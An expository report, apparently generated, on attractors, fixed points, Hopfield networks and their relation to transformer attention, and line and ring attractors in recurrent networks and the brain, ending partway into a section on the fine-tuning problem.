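# Attractors and low-dimensional manifolds in recurrent networks and transformers

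## What an attractor is and what plays the role of state in a sequence model

An attractor is a set of states that a changing system approaches from nearby and then stays in. The idea comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which covers anything that changes by a rule, such as a pendulum or the weather. Neural networks that read or write sequences also change by a rule. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sentence word by word and revises one list of numbers after each word. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, passes its numbers through a stack of layers, produces a piece of text, and runs again on the lengthened text. Researchers describe both in terms from dynamical systems. They use these terms to explain how an RNN holds a memory, but their use for transformers is less settled, mostly because it is harder to say what the state is and which rule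 repeats.

### States, fixed points and basins

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables together with all the rules that determine how they change. The state is the value of those variables at one moment. For a recurrent network the rule is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).

Here h(t) is the state, a list of numbers with one entry per unit. The input x(t) might be a vector that represents the current word, and F is the learned update function. In the simplest networks, F multiplies the state and the input by weights, adds the results and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The state has to be complete, meaning that h(t+1) can depend on the past only through h(t) and x(t). The successive states form a trajectory.

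Most of the classical definitions assume that the input stays constant, so that the same map acts at every step. The smallest useful example is a single unit with weight 2 and no input:

h → tanh(2h).

Under the update x → tanh(2x), a state that starts at 0.1 moves through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957, then barely changes. It has reached a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, at about 0.96. Every positive start leads to this point, and every negative start leads to its mirror image at about −0.96. These two sets of starting states are the basins of attraction. Zero, the border between them, is also a fixed point, since tanh(0) = 0, but only a trajectory that starts at exactly zero stays there.

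In *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) define an attractor as a set of states with three properties. A state inside the set stays inside, states in some neighbourhood of the set converge to it, and no smaller part of the set has both of these properties. They relate the first property to memory and the second to the robustness of that memory.

The one-unit network shows both. Suppose it rests at −0.96 and receives an input x for one step, so that the update for that step is tanh(2h + x). An input of 1.5 moves the state to −0.39, which is still in the negative basin, and the state then returns through −0.66 and −0.86 to −0.96. An input of 2.5 moves it to +0.53, in the positive basin, and the state then rises to +0.96 and stays there without further input, so the unit has stored one bit. Hopfield networks store whole patterns on the same principle.

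A weak input can also flip the bit if it lasts. Under a steady input, the two attractors coexist only if the input is between about −0.53 and +0.53. An input of 0.6 removes the negative attractor, and the state drifts across zero in twelve steps. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat any changing input as a different map at each step, which can leave the state in its basin or push it out.

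The memory also depends on the weight. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) analyzes this one-unit network with an adjustable weight w. As w rises past 1, the network undergoes a bifurcation: the fixed point at zero becomes unstable and two stable ones appear, one on either side. With w = 0.5, every starting state decays to zero, so the network retains no memory of where it started. The same is true of any contractive network, meaning one whose update always brings two states closer together by at least some fixed factor. Ribeiro and colleagues note that such a system has a single fixed point, so it cannot hold one of several memories.

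An attractor can contain more than one state. If we change the weight in the example from 2 to −2, the state ends up alternating between +0.96 and −0.96. This is a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that nearby trajectories approach.

### Stability, time constants and chaos

Whether a fixed point attracts depends on how an update changes a small displacement from it. In the example, each update multiplies the displacement by approximately the slope of the map at the fixed point. At zero the slope is 2, so a displacement of 0.01 grows to about 0.02 and then 0.04. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so the same displacement shrinks to about 0.0017 in one step.

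A network with many units has a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a small change in unit j on the next value of unit i. Its eigenvalues take the place of the single slope. Each step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue λ, so k steps multiply it by λ^k. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) state in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that a fixed point is stable if the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is below 1, neutrally stable if it is exactly 1, and unstable if it is above 1.

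The size of λ also sets how long a disturbance lasts. The time constant

τ = 1/|ln|λ||

is the number of steps in which a decaying displacement falls to about 37% of its size. For λ = 0.17 that is roughly half a step. For 0.9 it is 9.5 steps, for 0.99 about 100 and for 0.999 about 1,000, so small differences near 1 matter a great deal. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, measured these constants in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that protect stored values. They had trained it to tell favourable from unfavourable Yelp reviews. The slowest direction kept its contents for about 1,000 tokens (words, roughly) and the next two for about 100, while the rest decayed faster. An average review had about 175 words, so the network could carry only a handful of quantities from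 the beginning of a review to its end.

Eigenvalues at a fixed point describe its neighbourhood only. For a trajectory that keeps moving, one multiplies the Jacobians J₁, J₂, … met along the way and takes the average growth rate:

Λ = limit, as K grows, of (1/K) · ln‖J_K ⋯ J₂ J₁‖.

Nearby trajectories converge if the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. For the map tanh(2h), every trajectory that does not start at zero has the exponent ln 0.17, about −1.8. Lyapunov exponents are also defined for networks with changing input, where they describe the response to that stream of inputs (Vogt, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2020, *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*).

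A positive exponent is not enough for chaos. The trajectory that stays at exactly zero in the example has an exponent of ln 2, about +0.69, but it never moves. Mikhaeil and colleagues also require that the trajectory never settle into a periodic pattern. A trajectory that meets both conditions and stays within bounds has to stretch and fold back without end. One example is the map x → 2x² − 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. If x is written as the cosine of an angle, each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The exponent is again ln 2, but here almost every trajectory wanders over the whole interval. Two trajectories whose starting points differ by one part in a million are unrelated after about twenty steps.

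The limit in the definition matters in practice. For the trajectory from 0.1 in tanh(2h), the exponent is +0.46 over the first three steps, because the state is still leaving zero, and −0.39 over the first six. Someone who saw only the first three steps would conclude that the system amplifies differences.

### Attractors that mathematicians dispute, and states that only last long

There is no single agreed definition of an attractor. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) reviewed the previous thirty years of definitions and found that they disagreed on whether an attractor must be stable. Milnor's own definition requires only that a randomly chosen starting state has a positive chance of converging to the attractor, and that no smaller set attracts the same starting states. One of the paper's examples is a point on a circle to which every trajectory converges, although a state just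 past the point travels all the way round before returning. This point also qualifies under the definition of Ribeiro and colleagues, since all nearby states eventually converge to it, but it fails any definition that requires nearby states to remain nearby. A claim that a network has an attractor could therefore mean that text like this eventually returns to the pattern, or that a small disturbance of the pattern stays small.

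A metastable state lasts a very long time, but the system eventually leaves it. A weak instability can produce such a state. In h → tanh(1.01h), zero is unstable, yet a start at 0.001 needs more than 450 steps to reach 0.1, so a shorter experiment would appear to show a fixed point. Noise can also make a state metastable. Khona and Fiete point out that random disturbances can drive a system out of a set it would otherwise never leave. With enough noise, a unit following h → tanh(2h) occasionally hops between +0.96 and −0.96, so its memory lasts only for a limited time, which grows as the noise weakens.

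### Low dimension without attraction

The dimension of a set of states is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, which is one for a line or a ring and two for a surface. A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space up close, though it may curve overall, as a ring or a sphere does. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that two or three of them accounted for about 90% of the variance in their trained network. PCA uses straight directions, so it needs two to describe a ring, even though the ring's dimension is one.

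Finding such a manifold does not show that it is an attractor. For example, a two-unit network might receive an angle at each step and set its state to the cosine and sine of that angle. Its states lie on a circle, and a state pushed off the circle returns one step later because the next input overwrites it. But if the input is held at zero, the state jumps to the point for angle zero, whatever the angle was before. This circle is a representation manifold, which encodes the angle without storing it. In a ring attractor, by contrast, every point of the ring is a fixed point, so the state stays at its last angle when the input stops.

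Khona and Fiete argue that in brains, low-dimensional activity and a quick return after a disturbance are necessary signs of an attractor but not sufficient ones, because low-dimensional input or a feedforward projection can produce both. Their deciding test is whether the same set of states persists when the input that could have shaped it is gone. The cells that track head direction in mammals pass this test, since their activity stays on the same ring during sleep. Much of the evidence on transformers shows only low-dimensional structure, and persistence is hard to test in a transformer because it always has text as input.

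### Three things a transformer repeats

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector. GPT-2 small, an old public model that researchers still use as a test case, has 50,257 possible tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute logits, one score per possible token. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature T, turns the results into probabilities and draws the next token.

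*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes the passage through the layers as a map, x → x + f(x), with the layer number as time. The state is the whole array of vectors, because attention makes each position depend on those before it. For a full GPT-2 context of 1,024 tokens, the state contains 786,432 numbers. Most studies plot only the vector at the last position, which is part of this state.

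The classical definition fits poorly here for two reasons. First, each layer has its own weights, so layer 6 may change a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged, and there is no single map that could have the state as a fixed point. Looped transformers avoid this problem because they apply the same layers repeatedly. Second, there are few layers, between 6 and about 100 by Farid's count, so we can't take an infinite limit. Finite-time exponents therefore have the weakness seen in the first three steps from 0.1.

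Whether the layers converge may depend on whether a researcher plots the raw vectors or their directions. Each layer normalizes the vectors before processing them. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves that normalization, apart from its learned settings and a tiny numerical correction, discards a vector's length and keeps a point on a sphere. But the layer adds its output to the original, unnormalized vector, so the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The directions can settle while the raw vectors keep growing.

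During generation, the model appends each new token to the context and processes the result again. Farid takes the whole context as the state. This state contains everything the model uses to predict the next token, but it grows by one token per step and never returns to an earlier value, so generation has no fixed points or cycles under this definition. If a text repeats one sentence forever, only its recent tokens are periodic. The model also processes the older copies, so its probabilities can change from one repetition to the next. Farid therefore treats statements about such loops as statements about a projection of the state.

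One fix is to limit the context to a fixed window. Pakniyat shows that generation then becomes a Markov chain with finitely many states, meaning a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. If the model always takes the most probable token, the text must eventually become periodic, because a deterministic rule on a finite set has to revisit a state. But GPT-2 small has about 10 to the power 4,814 different full windows, so the cycle could start very late. The theorem therefore does not explain why repetition loops appear within a few hundred tokens.

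When a model samples at any temperature above zero, every token has some probability, so any full window can eventually lead to any other. No smaller set of windows can then keep the text in it permanently. Strictly speaking, a model that samples freely has no attractor except the set of all full windows. It otherwise has only metastable states, and it is useful to measure how long they last.

Another approach is to accept that the state grows. While generating, a transformer stores the intermediate results of attention for all earlier tokens in its key-value cache, and Pakniyat proves that this cache is an exact internal state. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) describe the transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state has no size limit. In GPT-2 small, this state grows by 18,432 numbers per token. They also limited the cache's size by dropping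 entries, and in some cases came close to the full model's results with an eighth of the cache. The state that matters in practice may therefore be much smaller than the full cache.

Several studies of attractors in generation use a much smaller state still. Jaca, Benedek and Török (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, define the map on a window of hidden vectors, dropping the oldest and adding the newest at each step, but then analyse only the newest vector. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) treats the residual stream at one layer as the whole state space, with one basin for correct answers and one for false ones. Its evidence is that a disturbance at a single step turned a correct answer into a false one in 87.5% of cases, while turning a false answer into a correct one took intervention over several steps. This asymmetry is a real finding about the model, but one layer's vector does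 not determine what comes next, since two contexts can share that vector and differ in everything stored in the cache. A simpler explanation would also account for the asymmetry. Once a false token is in the context, the model reads it again at every later step, and correcting one vector at one step does not remove it.

The output of one run of a model can serve as the input of the next. If a model repeatedly paraphrases a text, seeing only the latest version and a fixed instruction each time, the state is that version of the text. This comes closest to the classical setting because the state can return to an earlier value, though sampling still adds noise. In a conversation, the model normally reads the entire transcript, so the state grows with each turn. Two copies of a model talking to each other form a closed system, whereas a person supplies outside input at every turn. Tools also supply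 outside input, and Pakniyat models their use as a jump in which generation stops and an outside result enters the context.

### Four questions for any claim about an attractor

1. *What is the state?* The chosen numbers, together with the input, have to determine what the system does next, or at least its probabilities. If they are only a part of the state, then what looks like a basin may reflect something stored in the rest.

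2. *What map is repeated?* In a recurrent network without input it is the same one at every step. Across the layers of an ordinary transformer it is a different one each time, and in generation it is the same model acting on an ever longer text.

3. *Do disturbed states return?* Someone has to push the system and watch. The conjecture in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) is that the layers act like a dynamical system that brings prompts on one subject, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, into the same region of activations. Any good classifier also brings related inputs together. Calling the region an attractor takes the further evidence that activations pushed out of it come back in later layers.

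4. *How long does the pattern last?* The answer should be a number of steps, with the noise level beside it. Without noise the bit in tanh(2h) lasts for ever. The slowest memory in the review-reading LSTM fades over about 1,000 tokens, and a pattern across the layers of GPT-2 small has twelve steps in which to show itself.

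## Discrete memories: Hopfield networks and their relation to attention

The unit with the update h → tanh(2h) stores one bit because it has two attractors. To store whole patterns, such as images, a network needs an attractor for each pattern, with a basin wide enough to include damaged copies. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes such a network. In its example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the full citation, with authors, journal and page. This kind of memory is called content-addressable because part of the content serves as the address.

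### An energy that only goes down

The network has N units with two possible values each. Hopfield mostly wrote these as 1 and 0, while later work uses +1 and −1, which gives shorter formulas. To store the patterns ξ¹, …, ξᴾ, one sets the weights to

W = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ^μ(ξ^μ)ᵀ, with zeros on the diagonal.

The weight between two units is positive if they agree in most patterns and negative if they mostly differ. The network updates one unit at a time, in random order. Unit i receives the input u_i = Σ_j W_ij s_j from the current state s and takes the sign of that input. If the input is zero, the unit keeps its value.

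These updates can never raise the energy

E = −½ sᵀWs.

Because W is symmetric and has a zero diagonal, s_i enters E only through the term −s_i u_i, and u_i does not depend on s_i. When a unit flips, it takes the sign of u_i, so E falls by 2|u_i|. Since every flip lowers E, the network never returns to a state it has left. It has only 2ᴺ states, so the flips must eventually stop, leaving the network at a fixed point.

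Four units are enough to see this at work. Storing (1, 1, −1, −1) gives the first unit weights of ¼ from the second unit and −¼ from the third and fourth. Suppose the first unit flips, so that the state is (−1, 1, −1, −1). Its input is

u₁ = ¼·1 + (−¼)·(−1) + (−¼)·(−1) = ¾,

which is positive, so the unit returns to +1. The energy falls from 0 to −1.5. The other three units already agree with their inputs, so the network repairs the pattern whatever the order of updates. With the first two units wrong, the outcome depends on the order. The state (−1, −1, −1, −1) is as far from the stored pattern as from its mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1), which has the same energy and is also a fixed point.

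The proof requires symmetric weights and single-unit updates. Two units that store (1, 1) have a weight of ½ between them. If both update at once, a network that starts at (1, −1) alternates between (−1, 1) and (1, −1) forever. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights. Most runs still settled in a stable state, but a few ended in a short cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region.

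### How many patterns fit

Each stored pattern adds noise to the recall of the others. If the network starts exactly at one of P random patterns, each unit receives a signal of size about 1 toward its correct value, plus noise from the other patterns with variance about P/N. A unit flips to the wrong value when this noise outweighs the signal. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the stored patterns were almost always stable when there were 5 of them. When there were 15, about half of the patterns led to stable states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to quite different states.

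Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of magnets to calculate the storage limit for very large networks. Recall works up to about 0.138N random patterns. At that load, the noise initially flips about 0.36% of the units, but these errors disturb other units, and the network settles with about 1.5% of them wrong. Above the limit, the stable states that closely resemble the patterns disappear all at once. If recall must be perfect, the limit falls to about N/(2 ln N). A network of 1,000 units can therefore store about 72 patterns without any error, or about 138 with about 15 wrong units each.

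The network also has spurious states, which are stable but were never stored. Besides the mirror images there are mixtures, such as the state in which every unit takes the majority value of three patterns. This state agrees with each of the three in about 75% of the units. A third kind, the spin-glass states, resembles no pattern in particular. Amit and colleagues found that when the network stores between 0.051N and 0.138N patterns, the spin-glass states have lower energy than the memories. Recall still works because the energy only decreases from its starting value, so the network can settle in a memory without reaching the lowest energy overall. When Hopfield started a network of 30 units and 5 memories from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in a memory or its mirror image and 10% in states with no obvious meaning.

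Moderate noise can help by destabilizing the mixtures. Suppose units sometimes take the wrong sign, and a temperature sets how often. In a very large network that stores a small, fixed number of patterns, the mixtures become unstable above a temperature of 0.46, while the memories remain stable up to 1. The energy barriers around a memory grow in proportion to N, so in a large network noise takes an extremely long time to push the state away from the memory.

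### Sharper energies hold more

Apart from a constant, Hopfield's energy is a sum of squares, −(1/2N) Σ_μ (ξ^μ·s)², where the overlap ξ^μ·s is N for a perfect match and typically about √N in size for an unrelated pattern. For 100 units the squares are 10,000 and 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns contribute as much as the correct one. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function F:

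E = −Σ_μ F(ξ^μ·s).

If F is the fourth power, the correct pattern contributes 100 million and an unrelated one contributes 10,000, so about ten thousand unrelated patterns together would match the correct one. Each update compares the energies for the two possible values of a unit and keeps the value with the lower energy. With F(x) = xⁿ, the capacity of a network of N units grows as Nⁿ⁻¹. For 1,000 units, the formula for perfect recall gives 72 patterns for n = 2 and about 24,000 for n = 3.

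Their smallest example has three units and four patterns, which are the four rows of a truth table: (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). With squares, all eight possible states have an energy of −12, so the network stores nothing. With cubes, the four patterns have an energy of −24 and the other four states have an energy of +24.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, used an exponential function for F and proved that the capacity then grows exponentially with N. They also found that the basins are almost as large as in the standard model, whereas later authors say that the basins vanish at the maximum of 2^(N/2) patterns. Both can be true because the basins shrink as the number of patterns approaches the maximum. A damaged cue overlaps less with its pattern, so it takes fewer competing patterns to prevent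 recall.

These capacities count patterns per unit of the state and leave out the additional hidden units that a network with ordinary pairwise connections needs to produce a steep energy. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a design in which the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. According to the paper, it grew at most linearly in earlier designs.

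### From the energy to attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential model to states made of real numbers. The stored patterns x₁, …, x_P are the columns of a matrix X, and ξ now denotes the state. The energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) ln Σ_i exp(β x_i·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant.

The first term lowers the energy when the state overlaps strongly with at least one pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. β controls how strongly the best match dominates.

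The update comes from the gradient of this energy. Differentiating the first term gives −Σ_i p_i x_i, where

p_i = exp(β x_i·ξ) / Σ_j exp(β x_j·ξ).

These p_i are positive and add up to 1. They form the vector p = softmax(βXᵀξ), so the full gradient is ξ − Xp. It is zero exactly where ξ = Xp, and the update sets the state to the right-hand side:

ξ → X softmax(βXᵀξ).

This step cannot raise the energy either. The first term of E is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent plane at the current state. Replacing the term with that plane gives a quadratic bowl that touches E at the current state and is nowhere below E. The bowl's minimum is at Xp, and moving there lowers E by at least ½‖Xp − ξ‖². Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges under repeated updates and that every limit point is a fixed point.

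In the smallest case, the stored patterns are the numbers +1 and −1, and the update becomes ξ → tanh(βξ). Setting β = 2 gives the one-unit network again, whose attractors at ±0.96 lie near the stored patterns but not on them. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) points out that softmax retrieval in general becomes exact only as β grows without limit. With β = 0.5, the only fixed point is zero, the average of the two patterns.

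With more patterns, there can also be fixed points that average over a group of similar patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call these metastable states, but repeated updates from nearby converge to them, so they are attractors as this report uses the term. Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. In their worked cases, the bound guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75, although the true capacity may be much higher.

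Attention has the same form. At each position, a transformer computes a query q and compares it with a key for every position it may read. It then takes a weighted average of the corresponding values. If the keys and values are the columns of K and V, and each key has d entries, the output is V softmax(Kᵀq/√d).

| Hopfield update | Attention |
|---|---|
| state ξ | query q, the vector at the current position times a learned matrix W_Q |
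| stored patterns X | keys K, the vectors at the readable positions times W_K |
| sharpness β | 1/√d |
| weights p = softmax(βXᵀξ) | attention weights softmax(Kᵀq/√d) |
| new state Xp | average of the values V, which come from a third matrix W_V |

The two sides are identical for a single attention head if the three learned matrices leave the vectors unchanged.

### Does a transformer settle into memories?

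The correspondence covers only one update, but an attractor is defined by what happens after many updates. The output of attention is not a new query, because the values come from their own matrix. That output then passes through the residual sum and a small network, and the next layer compares the result with different stored patterns. The energy argument does not cover any of these steps. The stored patterns are also the tokens of the current text, so the correspondence does not imply that facts from training are attractors.

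One update can still be enough. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that if a pattern differs enough from all the others and the query starts close to it, the first update lands extremely near the fixed point. In the two-pattern example with β = 5, one update moves the query from 0.5 to 0.987, and the fixed point is at 0.9999. In such cases, it makes little difference that a transformer does not repeat the update.

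"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" examines which case applies in practice in BERT, a language model from 2018. For each attention head, the paper counts how many tokens, starting with the highest weights, account for 90% of the attention. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of all tokens, while most in the last layers needed between 1/32 and 1/8. The paper interprets these counts as the sizes of the groups over which the fixed points average, but the counts only describe the first step. In the example with β = 2, a query of 0.1 gives the two patterns weights of 60% and 40%, which looks like an average over both. After repeated updates, the weights are 98% and 2%.

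More recent work suggests that stopping after one step is often better. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained single attention layers to remove noise from a vector. The context contained 500 clean samples from the same source, which changed from prompt to prompt. The learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, so the trained layer performed one step down a Hopfield energy built from the context. Smart et al. prove that, for samples of equal length and with the right β, this step approaches the best possible estimate as the context grows. Further steps can make the estimate worse because the state loses information about the noisy vector it started from.

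To see why in the two-pattern example, suppose the true value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and we observe 0.1 after adding Gaussian noise with variance 0.5. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is tanh(2·0.1) = 0.197, which is exactly one update with β = 2, and its expected squared error is 0.96. Iterating to the attractor gives 0.957 and raises the expected squared error to 1.54, because iterating turns weak evidence for +1 into near certainty.

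*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (Sargolzaei, 2026) points out that any part of the query perpendicular to all stored patterns has no effect on the weights and is missing from the output after one step. Further steps can merge different queries that start in the same region. When Sargolzaei iterated trained attention until it converged, retrieval accuracy fell to near chance. An ordinary transformer layer keeps the perpendicular part because it adds its output to the residual stream, which still contains the original vector.

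Even a single step of attention can be too sharp. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) analyses an attention layer whose keys are corrupted copies of hidden originals. In one case, there are 20 originals of 1,000 pixels, with 16 copies of each. About 74% of the pixels in each copy are correct, while a majority vote over the 16 copies would get nearly 99% right. At intermediate β, the layer averages over the copies of the correct original and comes close to the majority vote. At high β, it returns the single closest copy with its errors. On two standard sets of images, however, accuracy was best at a β above the point where one example starts to dominate, so the advantage of averaging depends on the data.

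Engineers who use Hopfield updates face the same choice. *HoReN* (2026), a method for editing what a language model answers, takes one partial step towards the stored corrections. Iterating to convergence would also pull unrelated questions towards those corrections and change their answers.

Other work tries to extend the correspondence from one update to the whole stack of layers. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats attention and the small networks between attention steps as updates that each lower a suitable energy. It remains unclear how the energy for those small networks relates to memory and whether convergence is guaranteed. If each layer has its own energy, a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) instead changes the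 architecture by adding a hidden state that persists from layer to layer, so its results do not show that ordinary transformers behave this way. So far, the evidence supports describing attention as a weighted lookup in the current text, but does not show that the model settles into a memory.

### Why stable storage is hard to learn

Hopfield's rule sets the weights directly from the memories. A recurrent network that learns from examples has to find its attractors by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that the property that makes an attractor a reliable memory also makes it hard to learn.

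Suppose an input at time t decides which attractor the network enters, and the error appears at a later time T. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the state h(t) would affect h(T). The chain rule gives this as a product of the Jacobians along the way:

∂h(T)/∂h(t) = J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{t+1}.

To hold the memory despite noise, the state has to stay where each update multiplies small displacements by at most some λ < 1. The product is then at most λ^(T − t), so the learning signal shrinks at the same rate as the noise. In the unit with weight 2, the slope at the attractor is about 0.17, and after 20 steps less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the signal remains. Near zero the slope is 2 and the signal grows, but there even the slightest noise determines which attractor the state reaches.

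The gradient for the weights adds up the effects of all earlier times. When the distant terms vanish, the recent ones dominate, and the network learns short-range connections even if long-range ones would work better.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a single tanh unit. It had to keep the sign set by its first three inputs while noise arrived at every later step. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and success became very rare as the sequences grew longer. Simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients, solved the task but needed about ten times as much training as the other methods. The unit could therefore store the sign, but finding the weights by gradient descent was difficult. Bengio and colleagues did not rule out such training, and noted that starting with short sequences can bring the weights into the right region.

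Attention largely avoids this problem. Earlier keys and values stay in the cache unchanged, and within a layer the gradient reaches any earlier token in a single step. A transformer can therefore use a word from thousands of tokens ago without storing it in an attractor.

Recurrent networks needed a different remedy, and the most successful was gating. The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, keeps its memory in a cell c. In the form now common, the update is

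c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t),

where g is the new content and the gates f and i take values between 0 and 1 that depend on the input and the current state. Along the direct path from one cell value to the next, the derivative is f. With f = 0.5, a millionth of the signal remains after 20 steps. With f = 0.999, 98% remains.

When f is close to 1, the cell loses most of its contraction and barely corrects disturbances, so the network has to keep them out by holding i near zero. It must also learn when to open each gate, and any error that enters the cell lasts a long time. Gating therefore eased the trade-off but did not remove it. With f = 1 and i = 0, every value of c is a fixed point, so the cell can hold a continuous quantity as well as a bit.

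## Continuous memories: line and ring attractors

A network with a few separate attractors can't store a continuous quantity, such as gaze direction, because it pulls nearby values like 0.30 and 0.31 to the same stored state. To store such a quantity, a network needs a continuum of fixed points, like the one in an LSTM cell whose forget gate f stays at 1. If these points form a line or ring that attracts nearby states, they make up a continuous attractor.

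### How a line of fixed points holds a number

Two units that inhibit each other are enough. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, use this example, which changes continuously in time instead of in steps:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets [ ]₊ turn negative numbers into zero. Each unit decays on its own and receives a constant drive of 1, minus the other unit's activity. Both rates of change are zero wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1, so every point on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. The stored number is the difference d = x₁ − x₂, which can take any value from −1 to 1.

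Near the line, subtracting the equations gives dd/dt = 0 for the difference d, and adding them gives ds/dt = −2(s − 1) for the sum s = x₁ + x₂. A state pushed to (0.7, 0.5) moves back to the line at (0.6, 0.4), because the sum returns to 1 while the difference stays at 0.2. The eigenvalues are 0 along the line and −2 across it. In continuous time, an eigenvalue μ multiplies a displacement by e^μ per unit of time, so these correspond to step-by-step eigenvalues of 1 and about 0.14.

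An eigenvalue of 1 also lets the network add up its inputs. Along the line, the update has the form

h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t),

and applying it t times gives

h(t) = λᵗh(0) + λᵗ⁻¹x(0) + λᵗ⁻²x(1) + … + x(t−1).

With λ = 1, this is the starting value plus the sum of all inputs. If the inputs are velocities, the state is a position. With λ = 0.9, an input shrinks to 12% of its original size after 20 further updates.

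The brain needs such an integrator to control the eyes, because the command for a quick eye movement is a brief burst that encodes velocity, while the muscles need a steady signal to hold the eye in its new position. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) proposes that the persistent activity patterns in the integrator circuit, in the brainstem and cerebellum, form an attractive line of fixed points. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* models the circuit as a left and a right population whose activities trade off along a line, much as x₁ and x₂ do.

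The recordings that Khona and Fiete review support this account. After the command ends, the activity can stay at any of many levels, even in the dark. Single neurons do not keep firing after an injected current ends, and drugs that weaken the synapses make the integrator leak, so the memory depends on feedback between neurons.

### Rings for directions

A direction returns to its starting value after a full turn, so its natural attractor is a ring. In the standard model, each neuron has a preferred direction θ_i, and the weight between two neurons depends only on the difference between their directions, for example

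W_ij = J_I + J_E cos(θ_i − θ_j),

with J_I negative and J_E positive. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other and inhibit the rest, which produces a bump of activity around one direction. Since the weights look the same from every direction, a bump elsewhere on the ring should sustain itself equally well.

With N neurons, however, this symmetry covers only rotations by a whole number of neurons. Ságodi and colleagues found that one well-established model has N stable fixed points instead of a continuum. A model of the fruit fly's compass with the cosine weights above can have an exact continuum, even with six neurons, but only for suitable weights.

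The bump has to move when the head turns. Khona and Fiete describe a way to do this with two copies of the ring, one whose connections point slightly clockwise and one whose connections point slightly anticlockwise. When the head is still, their effects on the bump cancel out. When the head turns, a signal strengthens one copy, and the bump moves until the signal stops. The wiring of the fly's compass has this double arrangement.

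In mammals, researchers have mapped the states of a head-direction circuit with several thousand neurons and found that they form a single ring. After natural deviations from the ring, the states return to it, and equal turns of the head correspond to equal distances along it. The ring also persists during sleep. According to Khona and Fiete, these findings are arguably the most direct evidence for a continuous attractor in the brain.

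Even a perfect continuous attractor corrects only the noise that pushes activity off the manifold. Random errors along the manifold accumulate, with a variance proportional to elapsed time and inversely proportional to the number of neurons. When monkeys remember a direction, the bump of activity drifts randomly in this way during the delay, and its position predicts the animal's error.

A network can stop the wandering by breaking the ring into separate attractors, but this reduces the memory's resolution. *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* (2025) discusses a model of this kind by Kilpatrick and Ermentrout, with n equally spaced states. With 36 states on a ring, for example, the memory resists small disturbances but can be wrong by up to 5 degrees as soon as it is stored.

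### The fine-tuning problem

The eigenvalue λ along the line has to be almost exactly 1. Over 100 steps, the network loses about 63% of the stored value if λ = 0.99, and the value grows to 2.7 times its original size if λ = 1.01.

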